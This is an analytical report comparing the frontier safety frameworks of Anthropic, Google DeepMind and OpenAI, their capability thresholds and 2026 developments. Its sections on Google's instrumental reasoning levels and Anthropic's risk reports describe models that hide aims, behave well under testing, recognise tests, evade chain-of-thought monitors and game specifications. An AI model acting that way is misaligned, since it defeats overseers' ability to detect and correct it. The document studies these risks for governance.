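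At the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no one who might misuse its models would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a model or stealing its weights. The argument should cover even teams backed by a leading state and malicious insiders with the highest access, specifically including the developer's own chief executive.

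The developer should also argue that its models have not been trained with dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, "or are otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm." This is the closest the policy comes to requiring developers to show alignment. Because of the "or," a developer that could not show that a model has no dangerous goals might still meet the condition by arguing that its monitoring and restrictions would stop the model from doing serious damage. Even showing that a model has no dangerous goals is narrower than showing full alignment, as was the affirmative case Anthropic imagined in 2023.

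Anthropic expects developers to make this case with "some combination" of internal restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that models do not tend to deceive and manipulate, but it does not say how much of the case must rest on that last element. It asks for very high standards of evidence because, at this point, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be able to falsify it. Developers would have to consider carefully whether their key evidence came from the systems they were assessing.

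All of this is a recommendation, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Its own plans at this threshold are more modest. It will examine Claude's behaviour systematically and use interpretability and adversarial testing to check its methods. It will also work towards an "eyes on everything" state, with complete records of critical AI development and AI systems searching those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. These plans to look for misalignment do not include a result that Anthropic must obtain before it continues. Anthropic also says that it cannot, on its own, guarantee the safety level of AI this advanced.

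### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated R&D threshold.

In the first case, Anthropic is clearly ahead. If it has built such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as long as necessary, unless it believes it has lost its lead. Something like the alignment condition binds Anthropic only in this case.

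Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It would then have to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. A weaker commitment applies more widely. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

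Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if Anthropic and two competitors are close together and one competitor has poor safeguards, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors do not all have strong protections. Anthropic gave this same kind of race as its reason for rewriting the policy. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it remained free to do so. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

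### What the rewrite gave up

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund consider the loss of the commitment to pause the most worrying change. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but it removed that language in version 3.0. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have been embarrassing in a way that publishing an unfavourable report is not.

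They also point out that the old promise had always been conditional, because of the footnote about competitors without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if others were careless, but now it starts from a lower one and raises it if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

The most important loss for alignment is probably the affirmative case about misaligned goals, which the 2025 policy required at AI R&D-4. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept the higher one, for dramatic acceleration, where it now only recommends a similar argument. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

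Despite this, they came to view the update more favourably. In their account, Anthropic had three choices. It could honour the pause commitment, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the footnote to escape it, which would encourage it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and say so, which they prefer. Part of the case for honesty is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have been very damaging to the company.

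This reasoning is convincing only if Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, which Williams and Freund say they already believed. Readers who believed the 2023 promise lost more. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made other binding promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for deploying models above a certain capability. Anthropic now sets its own goals, grades its own progress, and decides what to leave out of the public reports. They also worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding the new reports.

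### Crossing the threshold

The evidence on automated R&D changed quickly after February. Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) with the new policy, and in May METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated R&D. METR criticized Anthropic's use of staff surveys as evidence and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. It also thought the overall argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is how Anthropic later reached the threshold.

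The next report, published in August, covered the period up to 15 July. It included an internal model, called only "Model 2", that Anthropic did not plan to release and that was more powerful than its best released model. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

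The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a working example of an argument that does not depend on alignment alone. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent most of the harm from milder kinds. For hidden, pervasive misalignment, it claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is absent. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and its alignment tests.

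The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a sudden change would be a serious problem for any attempt to treat one successful argument as final.

On automated R&D, Anthropic reported in August that AI was accelerating its work by less than a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the report as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely to be too high than too low. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR judged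 it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. One set of figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by that date.

In September Anthropic again placed its new models below the threshold. The Claude Mythos 5.1 *System Card* (2026) reported that the model was well below the ability of Anthropic's human researchers. Three weeks later, the Claude Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) reported no sustained doubling that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

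METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes values both below and above 2, the estimate does not establish whether the rate has doubled. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

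The other parts of the definition looked easier to satisfy. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which would surely count as a substantial part, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

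Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the wording had changed. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the amendment of 10 November, it reported that it had determined that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic did not name those models or say how much acceleration it expected from them. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that this model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

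The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. There is a good reason to count expected acceleration, since benchmarks show how fast research was going some time ago, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to test than a measurement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on Anthropic's system cards, objects to the judgment about the model itself and cites METR's estimate against it. He also complains more generally that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by intuition.

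The November announcement gives some support to Williams and Freund's point about incentives. Anthropic declared, on disputed evidence, that it had met its highest threshold, and it did so under a policy that made the declaration much less burdensome for the company than before. However, the declaration appeared in a document for investors, where Anthropic had legal reasons to disclose risks, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

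It is not clear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. Anthropic's promises to delay and its rule on outside review apply to a "highly capable" model, and it has not classified any existing model that way. The promise that covers Anthropic being in the lead also includes models it will "imminently develop", but that promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

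On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

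As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It is also delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly short (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

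The 14-day wait differs from an if-then commitment because, as Anthropic worded it, the wait ends after a fixed time, whatever researchers have learned about the model by then. Researchers could use the time to look for signs of misalignment, but the rule does not require them to find the model safe.

### The four questions

1. **What is the highest defined level?** It is the automated R&D threshold, which has no number. The highest set of safeguards that Anthropic still calls by an ASL number is ASL-3, and it no longer plans to define ASL-4 or ASL-5.

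2. **Are its safeguards specified?** For the industry, Anthropic describes an argument that a developer should be able to make and the measures it would probably need, including security near RAND's SL4. For itself, it lists research, monitoring and reporting. It promises to meet the industry standard only in certain competitive situations.

3. **Does any level require evidence of alignment?** Anthropic recommends it at the misalignment and automated R&D thresholds, but as one element in a combination, and strong controls could make up for weak evidence. It commits itself to assessing alignment and reporting what it finds, without setting a standard that a model has to pass.

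4. **Has Anthropic stated when it would need no further level?** No. It expects its recommendations to change significantly as it learns more, and it has suggested adding thresholds below automated R&D, though none above it. The list therefore stops where Anthropic expects AI to begin improving itself at a growing pace, and it has not said what a developer would have to show about the models that come after that.

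## Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate critical capability levels (CCLs) for each domain of severe risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than a single scale of safety levels. A CCL is a capability level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company defines each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and determining the minimum capabilities the model would need. A model can be past a CCL in one domain and far below one in another, so it has no overall rating.

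Misalignment is the domain most relevant to whether the framework defines a final level. For fourteen months, the framework included a level for models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their reasoning. Google DeepMind had no safeguard to propose for such models and removed the level in April 2026.

### Four versions

Google DeepMind has published four versions of the framework. Version 1.0, in May 2024, set levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). Version 2.0, in February 2025, removed the separate autonomy domain and introduced levels for deceptive alignment. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation. Version 3.1, in April 2026, merged misalignment with ML R&D and created a lower tier of thresholds. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises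 security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

Some of the levels became vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), one cyber level applied to models that made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper, and one ML R&D level gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration. Version 3.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), omits both numbers. The cyber level now depends on whether the model's help would add to expected harm "at severe scale", and the ML R&D level on whether progress has accelerated substantially from "historical rates".

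In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described this as sharpening the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The new definitions may well identify those threats better, but they make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a model has reached a level. By contrast, Anthropic made the wording of its own threshold more exact in 2026.

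The manipulation domain covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI had stopped treating persuasiveness as a risk category earlier in 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this ability, including studies with human participants.

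### The highest level in each domain

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five critical capability levels (CCLs) in four domains. The table lists the highest CCL in each domain and the security that Google recommends for the weights of a model that reaches it.

| Domain | Highest critical level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | CBRN uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
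| Cyber | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add to expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding to expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

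The fifth CCL, ML R&D acceleration level 1, is below the automation level. It applies when Google has used a model to accelerate AI development and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. It calls for Level 3 security.

The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for Level 2+, which is Google's own. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for example through background checks and a security team that can respond at any hour. Google raised the three misuse domains from Level 2 to Level 2+ in version 3.1. It thinks the benefit of stronger security for the cyber level probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation, because defenders could also use AI to protect themselves.

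Google recommends much stronger security for the automation level because anyone with such a model and enough computing power might quickly reach capabilities far beyond those in the other CCLs. It says the whole field would have to adopt this standard. Google has not defined a higher level for the much more powerful models that could follow.

All five critical capability levels (CCLs) are numbered 1. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind mentioned "higher CCLs within existing domains" as possible future work, but it has not added any to the misuse domains since. The only level numbered 2 in versions 2.0 and 3.0 was for models that could evade monitoring.

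### When people cannot monitor a model's reasoning

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind defined deceptive alignment as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control, but took no position on how likely this was. It based its levels for this risk on the abilities a model would need to undermine control. It grouped these under instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. For instance, a model with a hidden aim might conclude that it should behave well during testing.

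The two most important abilities were situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it is running in. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight.

A model reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further mitigations, Google DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company proposed automated monitoring as the mitigation and planned to use it in high-stakes deployments. A separate system would read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, for signs of scheming.

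A model reached Level 2 when Google DeepMind could not detect or rule out the same danger even with monitoring. In the mitigations column, the company wrote "Future work" and said it was researching approaches.

The two levels correspond to two safety cases. A developer can first argue that a model is below Level 1 and so cannot substantially undermine human control. Once that is no longer true, the developer can argue that its monitoring would catch malicious behaviour, and support this with a control evaluation, a test in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. This second case must hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". A model reaches Level 2 when neither argument works.

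Level 2 was unusual because it depended on the developer's monitoring tools as well as the model. A better monitor could bring the same model back below the level, and a model might cross it without becoming more capable if it stopped writing its reasoning in readable form.

In the terms of *Safety Cases*, these are arguments from inability and control. The natural next step would be an argument from trustworthiness. For Level 2, Google DeepMind wrote only that additional mitigations "may be warranted". If it had required an argument from trustworthiness, a developer reaching that level would have had to show that its model was aligned.

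Version 2.0 allowed but did not require a pause when the available mitigations might not cover a model's risks. The response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until adequate mitigations were ready. This clause does not appear in version 3.0 or 3.1.

Google also became more tentative about the levels in version 3.0. It had previously written that it believed monitoring was an effective mitigation at Level 1, but now called it "one possible mitigation". It described the whole misalignment section as illustrative and gave no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable.

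Google also strengthened its rules on ML R&D in version 3.0. It had already required a safety case before making a model at one of the ML R&D levels generally available, and it began requiring one before large-scale internal use too. Flynn and colleagues explained that models able to accelerate AI research bring misalignment risks as well as misuse risks, partly because developers are likely to build them into their own work.

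### What changed in version 3.1

In version 3.1, Google combined misalignment and ML R&D into one domain. It kept the definition of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 almost word for word but renamed it the Stealth and Situational Awareness level and moved it to the new lower tier. Google also removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. Its change log lists the merger but not this removal.

| Version | Model could undermine control without further mitigations | Model could undermine control despite monitoring |
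| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1: automated monitoring of its reasoning | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2: future work |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | The same, as an illustration | The same, as an illustration |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Stealth and Situational Awareness level: periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if needed | No separate level |

The lower tier consists of tracked capability levels (TCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. There are two so far. One of them, in the CBRN domain, covers the same people as the critical level but less damaging attacks. Google says it applies its mitigation process to these levels proportionately, and it requires a safety case only at the critical ones.

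For a model at the stealth level, Google now promises to periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards. The assessments may cover the model's alignment, its capabilities and Google's defences against it, and must cover high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. This commitment is firmer than version 3.0's, even though the stealth level is now in a lower tier.

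Google still has not specified a mitigation for the old Level 2. For the most serious misalignment risks, it now relies on the two ML R&D critical levels, where it expects these risks might reach a severe scale. It describes a process for choosing safeguards at these levels and gives examples, including alignment training, auditing, monitoring and limits on what the model can do. Neither the process nor the examples are specific to models that can evade monitoring.

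Research ability is also only a rough guide to how well a model can evade oversight. A model might learn to hide its reasoning long before it could replace a team of Google researchers. Under version 3.1, it would then reach only the tracked level, the same level as models that a simple monitor could still catch.

Removing Level 2 probably did little to reduce protection, because Google had promised only research at that level. The assessments at the tracked level should also consider whether a model could get around its safeguards. The larger loss is that Google no longer has a named point at which it would have to acknowledge that monitoring had stopped working.

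### When Google accepts a risk

Under the framework, Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model has not reached any critical or tracked level. If it has reached one, acceptance usually depends on two conditions.

The first condition applies only to deployment outside the company. Google has to judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For misuse, it can consider how widely it is releasing the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies offer. If an equally capable public model has few protections, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk.

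For the ML R&D levels, it also applies to high-risk internal use. Google considers how well its safeguards work, along with evidence of how the model tends to behave.

The second condition is that Google's security reaches the recommended level or that Google otherwise judges it adequate, for example because it matches what competitors apply to similar models. Google may also decide that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It could therefore satisfy the framework with less than the recommended security if its competitors also fell short.

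Google made these conditions somewhat firmer in version 3.1 by removing the words "for example", which had introduced them in version 3.0 and left room for other grounds. But the deployment condition does not apply to further development at any level, so Google could keep training a model that had reached the automation level as long as it considered the weights secure enough.

The stealth level has an additional way to meet the deployment condition. Google can accept the risk if its mitigations are good enough, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm. The second option is an argument from alignment, and it can replace an argument that the safeguards work. Version 2.0 instead required the safety case to hold even if the model was trying to undermine control.

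This alternative is available only at the tracked level. At the ML R&D critical levels, evidence about propensities is only one of several considerations, so a good record of behaviour would not be enough without effective safeguards. This difference would make sense if Google thinks current methods for assessing alignment are too weak to rely on when the possible harm is severe, but Google does not explain the choice or set a standard for either kind of evidence.

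### What Google has found in Gemini models

Google sets an alert threshold just below each CCL to flag models that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, Google has to assess it more closely and make a response plan. The plan may include moving the threshold if the model turns out to be far from the CCL and the risks remain acceptable. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, according to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas.

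According to the AI Agent Index, Google DeepMind concluded that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had reached neither of the instrumental reasoning levels. Google DeepMind also wrote a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued in part that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness at the level of top human experts. The safety case relies on the model's inability to cause this harm, so it would not cover a model that had both abilities.

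Google's most powerful model in the autumn of 2026 was Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September the company said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels.

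Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which implies that Argon was below the acceleration level, since that level requires AI progress to have sped up substantially. Google also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated but people remained involved, which suggests that Argon was below the automation level too. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, Google's acceleration level does not take expected progress into account, since it applies only to a model that Google has already used to speed up AI development.

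The Argon report also goes beyond the framework's levels, with a broader assessment of the risk of losing control of the model and a separate alignment assessment. The alignment assessment covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose. Google is already collecting evidence about alignment, but no level in the framework requires a particular result for release.

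### The assumption of gradual progress

The case for adding levels over time depends partly on how suddenly capabilities can appear. Google DeepMind discussed this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its 2025 paper on severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). In version 3.1 of its framework, Google refers readers to the paper for more detail on safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

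One of the paper's main assumptions is approximate continuity, which means that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps if the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly smoothly. Progress could still be fast, because the paper allows for AI systems accelerating AI research. The inputs could then grow very quickly, and a gradual series of improvements could take place in a short time.

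Alert thresholds rely on capabilities increasing fairly gradually from one model to the next. Suppose Google tests a model and finds it just below an alert threshold. If the next model is only somewhat more capable, it will probably cross the alert threshold but not the critical level, giving Google time to prepare. If capabilities jump, the next model could pass both at once. Google says it may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress is too fast for the existing buffer.

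Continuity also gives Google a reason not to define every level now. If each generation of models resembles the last, developers can learn from existing models what the next level should contain. Google writes in version 3.1 of its framework that it cannot always anticipate the right mitigations for models beyond the current frontier, and may therefore choose them only when a model reaches the relevant level. The paper also assumes that AI capabilities will not stop at the level of the most capable humans, so the list of levels has no obvious end.

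Gradual progress can give a developer advance warning of a problem without making it easier to solve, and the warning is useful only if the developer can find a solution in time. Google DeepMind described Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 in February 2025, before any of its models had reached it, and still listed the mitigation as future work seven months later.

### Criticism of version 3.1

A member of GovAI's team reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considered it an improvement overall. The reviewer welcomed the stronger protection against insiders, and also the tracked levels, because they make Google manage some risks before they become severe. Google also kept a single framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had published separate documents to meet their legal obligations.

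The main criticism of the misalignment section is that the stealth level is vague. Google does not specify which tests would show that it can no longer rule out a model significantly undermining human control. The reviewer calls the stealth level arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The CBRN tracked level is also vague. It differs from the critical level only in covering "significant" instead of "severe" harm, and Google does not explain how to distinguish the two in practice.

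The reviewer also found that the new section on governance lacked detail. It does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review Google DeepMind's response plans, including an AGI Safety Council, but version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

External accountability is also limited. Google says it will involve outside experts as needed, but does not commit to when or to what information they would receive. The reviewer suggests that Google publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic does. The later Argon report partly does this for one model, but the framework does not require such reports.

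These criticisms matter more because the framework depends heavily on Google's judgment. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that it weighs safety against innovation. Because the threshold is vague and no decision-maker is named, outsiders would find it hard to show that Google had broken its own rules on misalignment.

### The four questions

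1. **What is the highest defined level?** Each domain has its own. The most demanding is ML R&D automation level 1, which calls for the strongest security. For misalignment specifically, the highest was Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 until Google removed it in April 2026.

2. **Are its safeguards specified?** Google specifies a security goal, RAND's SL4, but says the whole field would have to adopt it. For deployment it describes a process and gives examples of safeguards, and it may leave the final choice until a model reaches the level.

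3. **Does any level require evidence of alignment?** No level strictly requires it. At the stealth level, Google may rely on such evidence instead of showing that its safeguards work. At the ML R&D critical levels it considers how a model tends to behave, but it sets no result that the model has to achieve.

4. **Has Google stated when it would need no further level?** No. It reviews the framework at least once a year, expects it to "evolve substantially", and has not described anything it could show about a model that would make later levels unnecessary.

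## OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Critical is the highest level in both versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches Critical until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI did not specify any when it published that version. It first rated a model Critical in its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), using the 2025 thresholds.

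### The four grades of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would grade a model low, medium, high or critical in each. It described critical as "the maximal level of concern" and said its estimates of where the grades should begin were speculative.

OpenAI planned to grade each model twice. It would first test versions without safeguards, including some trained for the misuse being tested, to see how dangerous the model could be. It would then repeat the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release the model only if this second grade was medium or below, and develop it further only if the grade was high or below. If safeguards brought a model down from critical to high, for example, OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it. If the model stayed at critical, OpenAI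 could continue only with work that made it safer.

For a model that was critical before safeguards, OpenAI said it would also need "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly instructed to. This is the closest either version comes to requiring alignment at the top level. The condition was narrow, since a model could meet it and still carry out a devastating cyberattack for anyone who asked. OpenAI did not explain what would make the evidence dependable, and it left the condition out of the 2025 version.

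In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the 2023 document but thought its critical thresholds were too high. He also argued that OpenAI should halt before a model becomes critical, because a developer that stops afterwards already has a critical model. OpenAI had already partly addressed this concern. It promised to have safeguards ready by the time a model reached critical, and in one example scenario it stops training after forecasting that a model will become critical within six months.

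Mowshowitz also asked what would define a fifth level at which a developer should delete the model's weights as quickly as possible, and whether some of the Critical definitions already described such a model. OpenAI has not added a fifth level.

### The two thresholds since 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the low and medium grades because they had played no part in the company's decisions. High and Critical now describe what a model can do, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately. It tracks three categories of capability that could lead to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

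| Category | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention | Security controls; protection against misuse before release |
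| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal | Security controls; protection against misuse before release; protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
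| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent or a fivefold speed-up lasting several months | Security controls |

The two thresholds are meant to differ in kind. OpenAI's summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a High model would let more people make weapons that experts already know how to make. A Critical model could help an expert create a pathogen for which society has few defences.

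This distinction works less well for self-improvement. AI speeds up research at both thresholds, which differ mainly in how much. OpenAI treats High in this category largely as a warning. By that point, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical.

Because Critical covers any new route to severe harm, it has no upper limit. A model far more capable than the first to cross the threshold would still be Critical, so OpenAI has less need than Anthropic did to add another level.

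OpenAI also moved some of the thresholds. It made the first of two tests for Critical in cybersecurity easier to meet. In 2023 a model had to be able to exploit flaws across all software projects, but the 2025 test requires this only for many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI raised the threshold for AI research. A model that could autonomously find and validate a way to double computing efficiency would have been Critical in 2023, but now it would have to be a superhuman researcher or cause the fivefold speed-up.

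The first models that OpenAI assessed under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reported that both were below High in all three categories.

### A halt until the standard is written

For High models, OpenAI lists required security practices and gives examples of other safeguards and ways to test them. For Critical models, it makes essentially the same commitment in all three categories, which is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no Critical standard, and the detailed examples in its appendix are all for High models.

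OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Anthropic had made a similar plan in 2023 when it put off defining ASL-4. But OpenAI's version has a useful default, because the company has to stop development if it fails to write the Critical standard in time. Google's framework has no equivalent rule.

OpenAI has to write the missing standard to end the halt. A separate rule requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, so writing the standard should not be enough if OpenAI cannot meet it. However, OpenAI decides both what the standard contains and whether its safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block decisions. The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision.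 Changes to the framework follow the same process.

The 2023 rule had a more definite end, because OpenAI could resume once a model scored "high" or below with its safeguards in place. In version 2, OpenAI called repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and said it would assess each safeguard more thoroughly. The old method could understate the risk, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on the tests even though someone who gets past the refusals can still use all of its capabilities. But OpenAI replaced a required test result with a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

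The scope of the halt is also unclear. In 2023 OpenAI defined development as any activity that enhances the technology, and it exempted work to improve safety. The 2025 version omits both. OpenAI does not say whether it could keep using the model internally during a halt, or train other models of similar ability.

Critical is therefore not a final safety level. Development would stop only until OpenAI wrote a standard and met it, and the next frontier model would need its own assessment. OpenAI could keep Critical as its top level indefinitely, but approving one Critical model would provide little evidence about the safety of a much more capable successor.

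It is also unclear whether anyone knows how to write an adequate standard. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz wrote that he knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical capabilities, and he asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also described OpenAI's response to Critical capabilities as important but not worked out.

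### The self-improvement threshold in numbers

A model reaches Critical in self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is being a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is producing a new generation of models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for "several months". OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

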